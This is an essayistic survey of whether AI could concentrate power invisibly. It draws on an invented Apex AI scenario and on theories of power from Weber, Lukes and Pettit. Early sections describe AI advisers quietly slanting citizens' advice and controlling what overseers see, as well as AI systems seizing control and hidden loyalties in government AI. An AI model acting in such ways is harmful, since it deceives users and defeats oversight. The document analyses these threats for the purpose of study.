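# Whether concentration of power through AI can persist without visible rulers, struggle or oppression

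## What rule without visible rulers, struggle or oppression would mean

Power is concentrated when one actor or a small group can decide the matters that most affect everyone else, with no effective check. Monarchs, juntas and ruling parties have come close to this within single countries, but they needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. A few researchers now think advanced AI could remove that need by doing those people's work. Accounts of how this might happen often feature a coup, a dictator or a repressed population. A separate question is whether power could become just as concentrated, and stay that way, while nobody appears to rule, nobody fights back and nobody feels oppressed.

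*Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by Rose Hadshar of Forethought (2025) for the careers-advice website 80,000 Hours, illustrates what this could look like with an invented scenario. In 2029 an American company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists do, and its rivals follow within months. The US government, afraid that China will overtake it, puts all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

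By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a competitor, Paradox AI, which would give the combined firm 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would lead to collapse and Chinese victory, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger, usually cheaper versions of Apex or Paradox models, get a persuasive argument that it serves the national interest. By 2035 the economy has tripled. The executives could seize the council outright, "but they don't need to", because their systems draft most of its proposals, evaluate the options and determine what the other members see.

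Hadshar calls the story very stylised, and it depends on large assumptions. Apex is so far ahead that less advanced models cannot detect the traces of what its systems are doing, and nearly every channel of information runs through two firms. If a rival's model could detect those traces, a journalist or a suspicious council member could expose the executives.

Still, today's AI systems already do modest versions of this work. They advise people, draft their documents, filter what they read and, as agents, carry out tasks for them. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) notes that practical guidance is among the most common uses of AI assistants, and that a bias too small to matter in one conversation could, at scale, shift the distribution of power without anyone intending it. The biases it measured were slight. When 24 models were asked for help with requests that would shift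 power between people from countries on the American and Chinese sides, swapping the sides changed refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. Supply of these systems is concentrated in a few companies. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the language-model use that businesses buy through programming interfaces. However, these three companies compete and watch one another, which makes them very different from Apex's council.

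### Three absences

Apex AI's America has no visible ruler, no open struggle and no felt oppression. Each of these can be absent while the others remain. They are easy to confuse because, in the familiar picture of tyranny, people can see the tyrant, they suffer under him, and some of them fight.

| Case | Visible ruler? | Open struggle? | Felt oppression? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret backer runs a puppet government, and a suffering public riots against the ministers | No | Yes | Yes |
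| A known dictator governs people who hate him but see no point in resisting | Yes | No | Yes |
| A known and generous autocrat fights off rival factions while most people live well and have no complaint | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apex AI in 2035 | No | No | No |

Visible rulers, struggle and oppression each need separate evidence, because the absence of one is not evidence that the others are absent. People who do not struggle may be content, or they may have given up. Even if they are content, they may know who is in charge.

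A hidden ruler here means a person or group that holds concentrated power without the knowledge of those subject to it. Such a ruler can still be famous. The heads of Apex would presumably be among the best-known people in the country, but the public does not see that they decide things. Hadshar described a similar case in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, in which democracy has gone in spirit, as she put it, though not necessarily in form. Americans still vote, but biased AI systems run by large technology companies help to pick the candidates, who compete over who will offer the best handouts to a population without jobs. People go along with this because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

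The interview also shows how the absences can reinforce one another. Rising incomes remove a grievance, and without one, few people look for whoever is making the decisions. Hadshar's profile adds that rulers sure of keeping power would have less reason to repress anyone. The people in her stories are still disempowered, even if their incomes are rising, because they have lost the ability to influence the decisions and institutions that govern their lives.

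### What counts as power

Power is the ability of an actor to secure outcomes it favours, whether or not it uses that ability and whether or not anyone resists. In the most influential definition in the social sciences, Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance", on whatever basis. If this required actual resistance, it would be hard to say whether the Apex executives have power, since almost nobody resists them.

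The older English translation is misleading on this point. Gabriel's *Macht* (2018) reproduces Weber's German, *auch gegen Widerstreben*, "even against resistance". In *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, Anter takes this resistance to be potential, so the relationship exists whether the subject consents, hates the ruler or rebels, and ends only when the ruler can no longer enforce his will. On that reading the executives clearly have power, because in Hadshar's scenario they have the means to take over the council if it ever balked. Anter also points to Weber's word *Chance*, roughly "probability", which makes power a matter of degree.

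Weber had a second, narrower concept, *Herrschaft*, which translators render as "imperative control" or "rulership". It is the probability that a given group of people will obey a specific command. It requires someone who successfully gives orders and at least a minimum of willingness to obey them. A monopolist who can dictate terms to its customers does not have it. Nor does a big bank that can force smaller banks into a cartel, unless its managers give orders that the other banks obey as orders. By this test the Apex executives have no *Herrschaft* over the public, because they give citizens advice rather than orders, even though the advice is decisive. In Weber's vocabulary, "rule without visible rulers" is therefore mostly not rule, and it is better to ask about power. Weber also noted, however, that chiefs often present themselves as the servants of those they govern, and he thought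 this did not disprove that the relationship was authoritarian.

In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) rejects the idea that social power requires a capacity to overcome resistance. He defines an agent's power within a social context *c* as the capacity to bring about outcomes *O* with the assistance of agents *X* and despite the resistance of agents *Y*, where either *X* or *Y* may be empty. The scenario fits this definition, with *Y* nearly empty and *X* containing the council members who vote for what the models recommend and the citizens who repeat what their advisers told them. Most of these people would say that they had made up their own minds.

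This permissive definition could mistake luck for power. A company that always favours whatever the voters already want gets its favoured outcome every time, but only because it is agreeable or lucky. It has power if the outcome would change when its wishes changed. If the Apex executives had wanted the merger to fail, the same economic models could have produced warnings against it, and the same advisers could have explained why it was a bad idea. This test is hard to apply to a real institution because nobody can rerun the decision with different executives.

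### Extreme concentration

Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, who write on the governance of AI, start from Weber and add what he left out. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as the ability of an actor to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". The word "including" settles the matter that Weber's translators left doubtful. They then define the extreme case, which has three components:

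1. AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power, which may be economic, political, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe).
2. The actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people severely.
3. The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

The first component covers unequal access to the best models, chips and data centres, and the advantage an actor gains by combining AI with something it already has, such as a security service. The third covers several ways an order can become entrenched. A leader with loyal AI systems no longer depends on generals and senior officials. Ordinary people lose the bargaining power that came from their labour. A lead in AI keeps rivals from mounting a challenge, values built into AI systems outlast the people who chose them, and a society may become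 unable to do without its AI systems.

Weber's definition can apply to a relationship that lasts an afternoon, while theirs covers only conditions of a whole society that are severe and entrenched enough. Their definition does not require the majority to know who holds the power or to mind, so a prosperous and cheerful population could meet it in full. Their list of ways to disempower people includes manipulation and curating information, which plainly work better if no one notices.

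Stead and Hobbs say that power must be exercised to cause harm, so the second component of their definition excludes an actor who could decide everything but never intervened. The plainer notion of concentrated power covers that actor, because it depends only on what the actor can do. The Apex executives fall under both, since they steer every major decision. Other wordings would draw the line elsewhere. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* describes "durable control over the lives of everyone else", which sounds more intimate than anything Apex does. The subject is young, and Hadshar reports in *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that there is no consensus yet. Some people worry about one or a few rulers, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power.

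### Who ends up with the power, and how

Hadshar sorts the possibilities into a two-by-two grid, according to whether humans or AI systems end up with the power, and whether they sought it or it emerged from processes that nobody steered towards that result. A chief executive who plants secret loyalties in the AI systems that governments use is an example of humans seeking power. If automation makes the owners of AI so rich that governments come to depend on them, humans also end up with the power, but perhaps without a plan. This is emergent concentration, which results from competition and many separate decisions. In the third case, AI systems seize control for themselves. The fourth is gradual disempowerment, in which human influence declines as AI takes over more of what economies and states do.

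She treats both axes as spectrums and expects most real cases to be mixed. In the Apex AI case, for example, a race with China creates the council, and the executives then deliberately exploit it. She thinks the distinction between seeking and emergence matters more than the one between sudden and gradual. An entirely deliberate power grab can unfold gradually over years, while a collapse in people's ability to work out what is true could disempower them quickly without anyone planning it.

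Emergent concentration, which makes up half of the grid, differs from what Hadshar calls a power shift, in which humans lose their influence to many AI systems or institutions, none of which holds it alone. Hadshar says she has no firm view on how likely a power shift is compared with concentration. A power shift and hidden rule could look the same to the people living under them, who would find that voting and protesting change little and would be unable to name anyone responsible. After a power shift there is no such person to name, but removing a hidden ruler would change things. Emergent concentration resembles hidden rule in this respect, because someone ends up able to decide, even if nobody set out to gain that power.

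### What a "yes" would require

For an arrangement to show that power can persist in the way the scenario suggests, the power has to be concentrated. A shift in power is not enough, and neither is wealth or a large market share that courts, competitors or voters can still check. The power also has to be unnoticed or uncontested, meaning that people are either unaware of it or know about it and don't object. If they keep quiet only out of fear, they do feel oppressed, and the case is an ordinary tyranny without open resistance.

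Such rule would also have to last. The Apex AI story in *Extreme power concentration* shows little about this because it stops in 2035, six years after the breakthrough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that an account of permanent disempowerment must also explain why the available means of correction fail. For Apex, these would include elections, courts, the press, the six other seats on the council, Paradox's engineers before the merger and any employee who objected on moral grounds. Longview Philanthropy adds slower ways in which authoritarian rule has ended, such as the death of leaders, foreign intervention and revolt. All of these would have to keep failing without the failures attracting attention.

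The conditions are also hard to meet together, because the more an actor decides of what matters to people, the more reason they have to wonder who is deciding, and the more decisions there are to trace. An actor who decides very little is easy to overlook, but it is doubtful that power is concentrated in that case.

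## Theories of power that works without open conflict

Power that nobody contests leaves few traces, and political scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone can detect it. The argument began over who ran America. Floyd Hunter, in *Community Power Structure* (1953), reported that a small group of leaders settled policy in a city of half a million people, and that most residents had no voice in it. C. Wright Mills, in *The Power Elite* (1956), made a similar claim about the whole country. Mills thought that the people at the top of the corporations, the government and the military were in a position to make decisions, and that this mattered more than whether they made any particular one. Other researchers wanted proof, and the dispute over what counted as proof produced three views of power.

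The steel town of Gary, Indiana, makes these theories easier to compare. US Steel built Gary and brought it prosperity and heavy air pollution. The neighbouring city of East Chicago was just as polluted and had a similar population, but it acted against air pollution in 1949, while Gary did not do so until 1962. Matthew Crenson tried to explain this difference in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Lukes made Crenson's study his main example in *Power* (2005), the core of which dates from 1974.

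### Winning disputes

Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed measuring one actor's power over another by how far the first, A, can change what the second, B, does. If B would have acted the same way without A, then A has no power over B in that matter. A man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, although they all comply, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who makes them turn off a road they meant to follow does have power over them. Dahl measured the amount of power, *M*, as a difference between two probabilities:

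*M* = P(B does *x*, given that A does *w*) − P(B does *x*, given that A does not do *w*)

Suppose the Senate would raise taxes with a probability of 0.4 if the president appealed for the increase on television, and 0.1 if he didn't. *M*, the difference between the two probabilities, is then 0.3. A professor who threatens to fail a student for not reading a certain book over the holidays might raise the probability that the student reads it from 0.01 to 0.99, which makes *M* 0.98. If the two probabilities are equal, *M* is zero and A has no power over B in that matter.

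Dahl doubted that anyone could add up measures of power over different matters. He could get ten students to take an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave town, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He saw no valid way to say who had more power, because there is no common scale for the kind of response, the number of people who respond and the change in the probability that they do. This is a problem for any claim that power is concentrated, because it treats influence over wages, wars and planning permission as one quantity. The claim is safest where one actor has the advantage in nearly every important matter, because then nobody needs to weigh one matter against another.

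His approach could in principle expose a hidden ruler. He imagined a company president whose top officials comply with every new policy he announces. An investigation then finds that the head of sales had proposed each policy to him beforehand. Anyone with a full record of who proposed what, and when, could identify the head of sales as the person to watch.

Dahl wanted a hypothesis about power in whole cities that evidence could refute. In a 1958 article he argued that to show a ruling elite exists, researchers must identify a well-defined group, find a fair sample of key decisions on which its preferences conflict with those of other groups, and show that it regularly prevails. He then studied New Haven in *Who Governs?* (1961). As Lukes recounts, he examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and tabulated who had initiated successful proposals, who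 had vetoed those of others and who had lost. Different people won in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

If a researcher had used this method in Gary before anyone raised smoke as an issue, they would have found no disputes about it that US Steel could have won. Even after people raised the issue, the company seldom intervened directly in the town's deliberations, so it would hardly have appeared in the table.

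Lukes notes that Dahl's definition does not require open conflict, so the definition does not cause this problem. The difficulty is choosing what to compare. If *w* is a speech by US Steel against a clean-air ordinance, Gary's council might do nothing whether or not the company spoke, because it already feared the company's reaction. The two probabilities would then be equal and *M* would be zero. To detect the company's power, one would have to compare Gary with a similar town whose main employer nobody feared.

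### Keeping issues off the agenda

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that Dahl and his colleagues had missed half of the subject, because people also exercise power when they keep a matter from coming up for decision. In their book *Power and Poverty* (1970), they wrote that those who benefit from existing arrangements may suppress a demand before anyone voices it, keep it from reaching the body that could act on it, or ruin it when officials carry it out. They called such moves nondecisions. They borrowed the phrase "the mobilization of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who used it to describe organisation because any set of procedures lets some conflicts into politics and shuts others out.

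The evidence for this kind of power is grievances that never became political issues. To find them, a researcher would talk to people outside the political process and find out who or what blocked their complaints. In Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz traced how the mayor and business leaders deflected black residents' demands by making certain appointments and setting up task forces on poverty.

Gary had such complaints too. One campaigner recalled that US Steel's executives would agree that air pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head", but never did anything for or against controlling it. He wished there had been a fight, because then "something might have been accomplished". Crenson concluded that the company's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue off the agenda for years, without the company doing anything. When the threat of state or federal action finally put it there,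 the company influenced the content of the ordinance, again without acting.

This is good evidence that an employer can get its way without a struggle, but weaker evidence about why. Gary had one dominant company and a strong party organisation, while East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party, so the two cities differed in more than whom people feared. Crenson therefore also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities, and found that pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power. He also pointed out that clean air benefits everyone a little, while its costs fall heavily on a few companies, so opponents of a clean-air law care much more about it than supporters do. That imbalance, rather than intimidation, may explain some of the silence in Gary.

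*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate issues that someone covertly suppresses from issues that a general bias in the system keeps out. The distinction matters for deciding whether there is a hidden ruler. If a company has kept its smoke off a town's agenda, exposing the company could change things, but if the town's procedures favour large employers, the issue may stay off the agenda without anyone arranging it. Herrera's *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies a related idea, Susan Strange's concept of structural power, to AI. Whoever controls the finance, computing infrastructure and cloud platforms can shape what everyone else is able to do without influencing particular decisions.

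Bachrach and Baratz thought that an investigator who finds no conflict, open or covert, must presume that people agree with the way things are. They allowed that this agreement might not be genuine, but suggested that perhaps only a philosopher could fruitfully analyse that problem.

### Shaping what people want

Lukes argues that A has power over B when A can get B to do what B does not want to do, and also when A can determine what B wants. He calls it "the supreme and most insidious exercise of power" to prevent people from having grievances at all. They may accept their place because they can imagine no alternative, see it as natural and unchangeable, or value it as beneficial. Lukes calls the result a latent conflict between the interests of those with power and the real interests of the people they exclude. Real interests are what people would want if those with power over them had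 not shaped their wants, though the notion is contested.

In Gary, this would apply to residents who breathed the smoke and took it for granted. Crenson came close to describing them when he wrote that local institutions and leaders may have considerable control over "what people choose to care about". But most of his evidence concerns people who did care and achieved nothing, so Lukes places the study on the borderline between agenda control and the shaping of wants.

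John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) studies an Appalachian coal valley where a British-owned company held most of the land. The valley's people were poor but mostly did not challenge the company. Gaventa argued that they stopped making demands after repeated defeats, and that their silence then made their position look normal to them and their children. Even James Scott, who thinks subordinates usually see through their rulers, accepted that Gaventa's evidence supports two kinds of mental subordination, one in which people believe in the values that justify their position and one in which they merely think it is inevitable. But the company's power outlasted bitter mining strikes, which it and its allies won openly before the valley went quiet. The case therefore cannot show that power can be established without a struggle.

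Lukes also widened the concept of power by dropping the assumption that it must involve individuals who act deliberately. On his account, groups and institutions can exercise power, including by failing to act, and they can do so without knowing the effects if they could have found out about them. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if its managers don't know of the danger, because they could have discovered it. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power over smokers before anyone had supposed that smoking might be harmful. By this standard, an AI company whose models tilted its users' opinions would exercise power over them even if it had never checked for this effect. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites Lukes's book but goes further, treating some AI systems as holders of power in their own right.

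In the 2005 edition, Lukes also admitted that he had been wrong to define power as affecting people against their interests, because this confused power with one of its uses. Power is a capacity that its holder may never need to exercise, and someone can be powerful by serving other people's interests. For example, a ruler who made everyone richer would still have power over them.

### Tutelage, hegemony and discipline

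In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville described a despotism that would "degrade men without tormenting them". He feared that democratic peoples, equal to one another and absorbed in their private affairs, would come to live under "an immense and tutelary power". It would provide for their needs, manage their main concerns and cover society with a network of small, complicated rules. He asked whether it might also "spare them all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living".

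The ruler Tocqueville describes is in plain sight, so nobody needs to deceive citizens about who is in charge. They vote, and console themselves for being supervised by thinking that they chose their own guardians. They lose the habit of running things because somebody else does it competently, and eventually they would be poor at choosing even the guardians. Tocqueville feared this outcome but did not claim to have observed it. He put his hopes in local self-government, voluntary associations and a free press, which give people practice in acting together. If he was right, people who hand over more of their common affairs should become less able to take them back, which could be tested.

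Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist, wrote his *Prison Notebooks* in a fascist jail, trying to explain why revolution had failed in the West. His answer was hegemony, the leadership of a class that has won the consent of those beneath it. On a common reading, schools, churches and newspapers spread a view of the world that suits the leading class until people accept it as common sense. In normal times, a subordinate group then lives by a conception of the world that is "not its own but is borrowed from another group", though its actions occasionally show its own view.

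Hegemony, as Gramsci describes it, takes constant work. He observed that the Church keeps the faithful by tirelessly repeating the same arguments and maintaining a hierarchy of intellectuals, and that it suffered incalculable losses when the French Revolution broke its contact with the faithful. The priests, teachers and editors who do this work know something of what they are doing, and an investigator could talk to them.

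According to Lukes, Adam Przeworski understands hegemony in a more material way. He thinks that a few people can be mistaken about their interests but that "delusions cannot be perpetuated on a mass scale". On his account, workers consent to capitalism because they can improve their lives within it, and they will stop consenting if the gains fall below some limit. In a prosperous society under concentrated power, consent based on belief could survive a slump, at least while the teaching continued, whereas consent based on rising incomes would require the rulers to keep raising them.

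Michel Foucault, a French historian and philosopher, described a kind of power that does not need even a ruling class. *Discipline and Punish* (1975) illustrates it with the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison with a ring of cells around a central tower. The inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching, so they always behave as if one were. "Any individual, taken almost at random, can operate the machine", Foucault wrote, and it would work for a while with nobody in the tower. He thought that schools, hospitals, barracks and factories trained people in much the same way, through timetables, examinations, records and ideas of what is normal, until they supervised themselves. A year later, in the first volume of *The History of Sexuality*, he wrote that the tactics of power have clear aims, yet often "no one is there to have invented them".

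All three accounts could apply to Gary, but an investigator would look for different evidence under each. An investigator following Tocqueville would start at city hall, expecting to find that residents had gladly left everything to it. One following Gramsci would examine how schools and newspapers had taught people to equate the good of US Steel with the good of the town. One following Foucault would study time clocks, foremen's reports and company medical exams, and would not expect to find that anyone in the boardroom had planned the result.

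If Foucault is right about a society, no one in it can decide things for everyone else, so its power is not concentrated in the sense that matters here. That is closer to a power shift than to hidden rule. The same practices could still serve a ruler, since a population that supervises itself needs few guards. Many readers took a more extreme claim from Foucault's earlier writings, that power wholly makes the people it acts on. Lukes rejects this claim, and Foucault later disowned it. If it were true, resistance would be unintelligible and Foucault would have had no standpoint from which to criticise anything.

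### Telling power from agreement

The sociologist Charles Tilly listed reasons why people might comply, without complaining openly, with arrangements that seem to hurt them. They may be rebelling covertly, or getting enough in return. Their pursuit of esteem or identity may draw them into the system. They may not recognise their interests, force and inertia may hold them in place, or they may lack the means to resist. Tilly's last answer was "all of the above", and Lukes agrees with him. Only the explanation that people don't recognise their interests requires that someone or something has misled them.

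According to Lukes, anyone who claims that A's power produced B's silence has to support two statements. The first is that B would have thought or acted differently without A's action or inaction. Open conflict provides evidence for this because the loser has said what he wanted, but without open conflict the investigator needs indirect grounds. The second statement identifies the mechanism by which A prevented B from thinking or acting differently.

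The Gary case meets both requirements. People generally prefer not to be poisoned, residents of East Chicago with similar backgrounds got their ordinance thirteen years earlier, and Crenson showed how US Steel's reputation and evasiveness held the issue back. But Lukes adds the condition that clean air would not have cost the town its jobs, which is a lot to assume about a town with one dominant employer. A family that understood the risks to its lungs might still have accepted the smoke to keep its wages. Its silence would then have been a reasonable response to bad options. US Steel would still have had power over the family, because it determined those options, but it would not have needed to shape what the family wanted.

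Most cases are harder than Gary. Lukes suggests looking for evidence in abnormal times, when the apparatus of power weakens and people may show what they think, as with the Czechs in 1968, when the communist government relaxed its control. He also suggests looking at what people do when they see a chance to escape. In India, low castes frequently adopted Brahmin customs in order to rise, though in theory the caste system forbade it. This casts doubt on the common view among outsiders that the system reflects a real consensus on values. Lukes concedes that someone who climbs a hierarchy may well accept it, so he puts more weight on the Untouchables who converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, religions that proclaimed equality.

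Critics who shared Dahl's approach thought this was unscientific. Nelson Polsby pointed out that for every event there are infinitely many things that did not happen, and asked who should choose the important ones. If outsiders choose, they will choose what they themselves care about. He also complained that an analyst who assigns real interests to a class can accuse it of false consciousness whenever it disagrees, so no evidence could count against the theory. Raymond Wolfinger raised a related problem with theories that predict people will rebel if left alone. If people don't rebel, either power stopped them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

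Lukes replies that power may exist even where it is difficult to show. That is correct, but it gives no reason to believe that the power exists. His better reply is that particular claims about it can be proved wrong. If East Chicago, with its several employers, had been as slow as Gary to act on smoke, that would have counted against Crenson's explanation. If the Czechs had gone on as before when the controls relaxed, that would have been evidence that their agreement was real. Wolfinger is right that one town where nobody raises an issue can never settle the matter, but a comparison between towns can make one explanation much more likely than another.

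The other charge is paternalism. Communist parties told workers what their objective interests were and ruled over them in the name of those interests, which Lukes calls an old and implausible story. His safeguard is that only B, not A, can decide what B's real interests are. B does this by choosing "under conditions of relative autonomy", free of A's power, for example by taking part in a democratic decision. On this view, an outsider can only claim that the people of Gary would choose clean air if US Steel had no power over them, and must wait for them to confirm or refute it.

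This only partly answers the charge of paternalism, since someone has to judge when a choice is independent enough, and everyone's wants are influenced by something. Lukes quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor, who observed that people generally come to like the foods they grew up with, and that calling this subjection to their culture would be pointless. To separate that kind of influence from the harmful kind, Lukes has to say what people need to live well, and he admits that reasonable people disagree about this. *power and luck* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion, that every conception of power reflects the moral and political outlook of whoever uses it. Two investigators could therefore agree on everything that had happened in a town and still disagree about whether its residents' contentment was genuine.

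Power is even harder to identify when people are persuaded by good arguments. If A persuades B with sound reasons, A has changed B's course, but B has accepted the reasons freely. Lukes was inclined to say both that this is power and that it is not, and he saw no way to resolve the contradiction. An AI adviser that gives millions of people the same sound argument for a merger raises this difficulty on a large scale. Experiments can show whether the advice changes opinions, but not whether the change counts as an exercise of power.

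Whether power is concentrated doesn't depend on real interests. An investigator could establish that outcomes in Gary followed US Steel's wishes, and would have changed if those wishes had, without judging whether the residents had been misled. Real interests matter only for the further claims that the residents' agreement is not genuine or that the arrangement harms them in ways they don't recognise.

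A long-lasting and all-embracing order could remove the evidence needed to detect this kind of power. Crenson relied on a comparison with East Chicago, and the Czech example relied on a period when the government relaxed its grip. If one system of advice and information covered every town and its controls never weakened, investigators would have no other town to compare and no period of looser control to study. They would also have no good grounds for concluding that people had been manipulated, because they couldn't tell whether people who had never known anything else were genuinely content or were the victims of very successful power.

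### Whose wishes become policy

The best-known attempt to measure influence across a whole country avoids these difficulties by taking people's preferences as given. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), collected 1,779 proposed changes in US policy that national surveys had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among those at the 90th percentile, whom they used to represent the economic elite. They also recorded which of 43 major interest groups and industries supported or opposed it, and whether the government adopted the change within four years of the survey.

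On its own, the opinion of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well. But when Gilens and Page put all three influences into one regression, with each scaled from 0 to 1, most of that relationship disappeared:

| Influence on adoption | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with the other two included |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens (middle income) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
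| Interest groups (balance for and against) | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence on policy. Their estimated coefficient for these citizens' preferences was 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when one affluent person in five supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. Newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page did not use that word to state their conclusion. They added that average citizens often get the policies they want, but only because the affluent happen to want them too. Average citizens would then be getting their way by luck, not through any power of their own.

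Critics questioned whether the data could support this. The opinions of the two income groups are highly correlated, at 0.78, which makes it hard to separate their effects in a regression. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), found that majorities of the middle class and the rich took the same side on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they differed, the rich got their way about 53% of the time and the middle class about 47%. With so few cases, chance alone could produce a gap of that size. Peter Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), argued that when two groups' preferences rise and fall together, policy will look much the same whichever group it follows. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the method tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people. The model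 also explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government adopted.

The coefficients therefore only weakly support the claim that a rich minority rules America. The win rates don't show that the middle class has equal power either, because they count a small disagreement over a minor programme the same as a large one over taxes. They also don't show who caused the outcome.

Both sides in this dispute measure power much as Dahl did in New Haven, by looking at whose preferences prevail. The 1,779 proposals in their data were all prominent enough for a survey company to ask about, so they would not include an issue that somebody had kept off the agenda, as US Steel did with smoke. The surveys also record what people wanted but not how they came to want it. If affluent people or organised groups had shaped middle-class preferences, the data would show the two groups agreeing and the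 government giving both what they asked for.

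## Domination without interference or an identifiable dominator

A population could form its wishes freely and get every policy it asked for, yet still depend on somebody's goodwill to get them. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which descends from Roman law and its sharp division between citizens and slaves, think such people are unfree. The tradition's leading modern theorists are the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit. Its central idea is domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere in one's life at will, even if it never does. If this view is right, a painless order can still wrong the people who live under it, and a critic can object to it without proving that anyone misled them about their real interests.

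### The kindly master

The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The law lets the master whip him whenever he likes, but the master leaves him alone for years. On the common liberal view, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices, so this slave has a good deal of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes two stranger results of this view. A slave becomes freer as he gets better at reading his master's moods and staying on his good side. A colony neglected by its empire becomes less free when it wins independence and its own government starts passing laws. In 1769, Joseph Priestley took the opposite view of Britain's lightly governed American colonies. If the people of England could make the colonists pay one penny, he wrote, they could make them pay "the last penny they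 have".

In steps, the republican argument is:

1. A slave is unfree even if his master never interferes with him.
2. So people can be unfree although nobody interferes with them.
3. The slaves of kind and cruel masters both have a master who could interfere whenever he liked, and free people do not.
4. The best explanation of why the kind master's slave is unfree is his exposure to that power.
5. So anyone exposed to such a power is to that extent unfree, however well its holder behaves.

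The fourth step is the weakest, because slaves have other things in common, such as a legal rank below everyone else's. But anyone who accepts the whole argument has a reason to object to Apex AI's America even if the executives use their position only for good.

Under Pettit's 1996 definition, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference here includes removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, and misleading someone about the options he has. So if the Apex executives slant the advice that citizens get about the merger, they are interfering, even though the citizens don't notice. Executives who could slant the advice but never did would be a closer parallel to the kindly master.

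### What makes power arbitrary

Republican theorists usually call a master's power arbitrary. Pettit now prefers "uncontrolled", which is clearer because "arbitrary" can suggest that the power is random or merely discretionary. A slave who can predict his master perfectly still has a master. Congress gives the Federal Reserve a great deal of discretion, but this does not make Americans less free as long as the Fed has to answer for how it serves the goals Congress gave it. Power can be uncontrolled without being unjust. If injustice were part of the definition, one would need a complete theory of justice before one could recognise a master.

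Republican theorists disagree about what counts as control. The political theorist Frank Lovett holds that power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it. Pettit thinks that the people subject to the power must control it themselves. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he does not dominate her because he is following her instructions.

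Lovett imagines a group that has long done as it liked with everyone else, but now agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules still favour the group, but Lovett concludes that it dominates the others less, because they know what to expect and need not curry favour. He even suggests that apartheid might have ceased to be domination, though it would still have been oppression, if officials had followed explicit rules strictly enough. That is hard to accept, because the people who wrote the rules could rewrite them without consulting anyone they ruled. Christopher McCammon preserves what is right in Lovett's view by distinguishing individual officials from the ruling group. Strict rules stop an official from acting on his own judgement alone, but the group as a whole may still make decisions without hearing anybody else.

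A hidden ruler's power counts as domination on both Lovett's and Pettit's accounts. People cannot know the rules that bind someone they have never heard of, or whose power they don't suspect, and they don't control him. A company that published its AI system's rules and reliably followed them might meet Lovett's standard, but it would not meet Pettit's if only the company could decide the rules.

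### Whether the mere possibility matters

The simplest liberal reply is that the kind master's slave is free to do most things, and that slavery is wrong for other reasons. This reply has some force, because a cruel master's slave is much worse off, and people who object to domination usually object to what the powerful did to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* asks whether there would be any history of European domination to tell if Columbus had sailed around the Americas and never landed. But Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, objected to slavery itself: "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". Many republicans now accept that interference matters too. Few people would want to live in a community that regulated their lives in minute detail, even if everyone knew the rules and officials never abused them.

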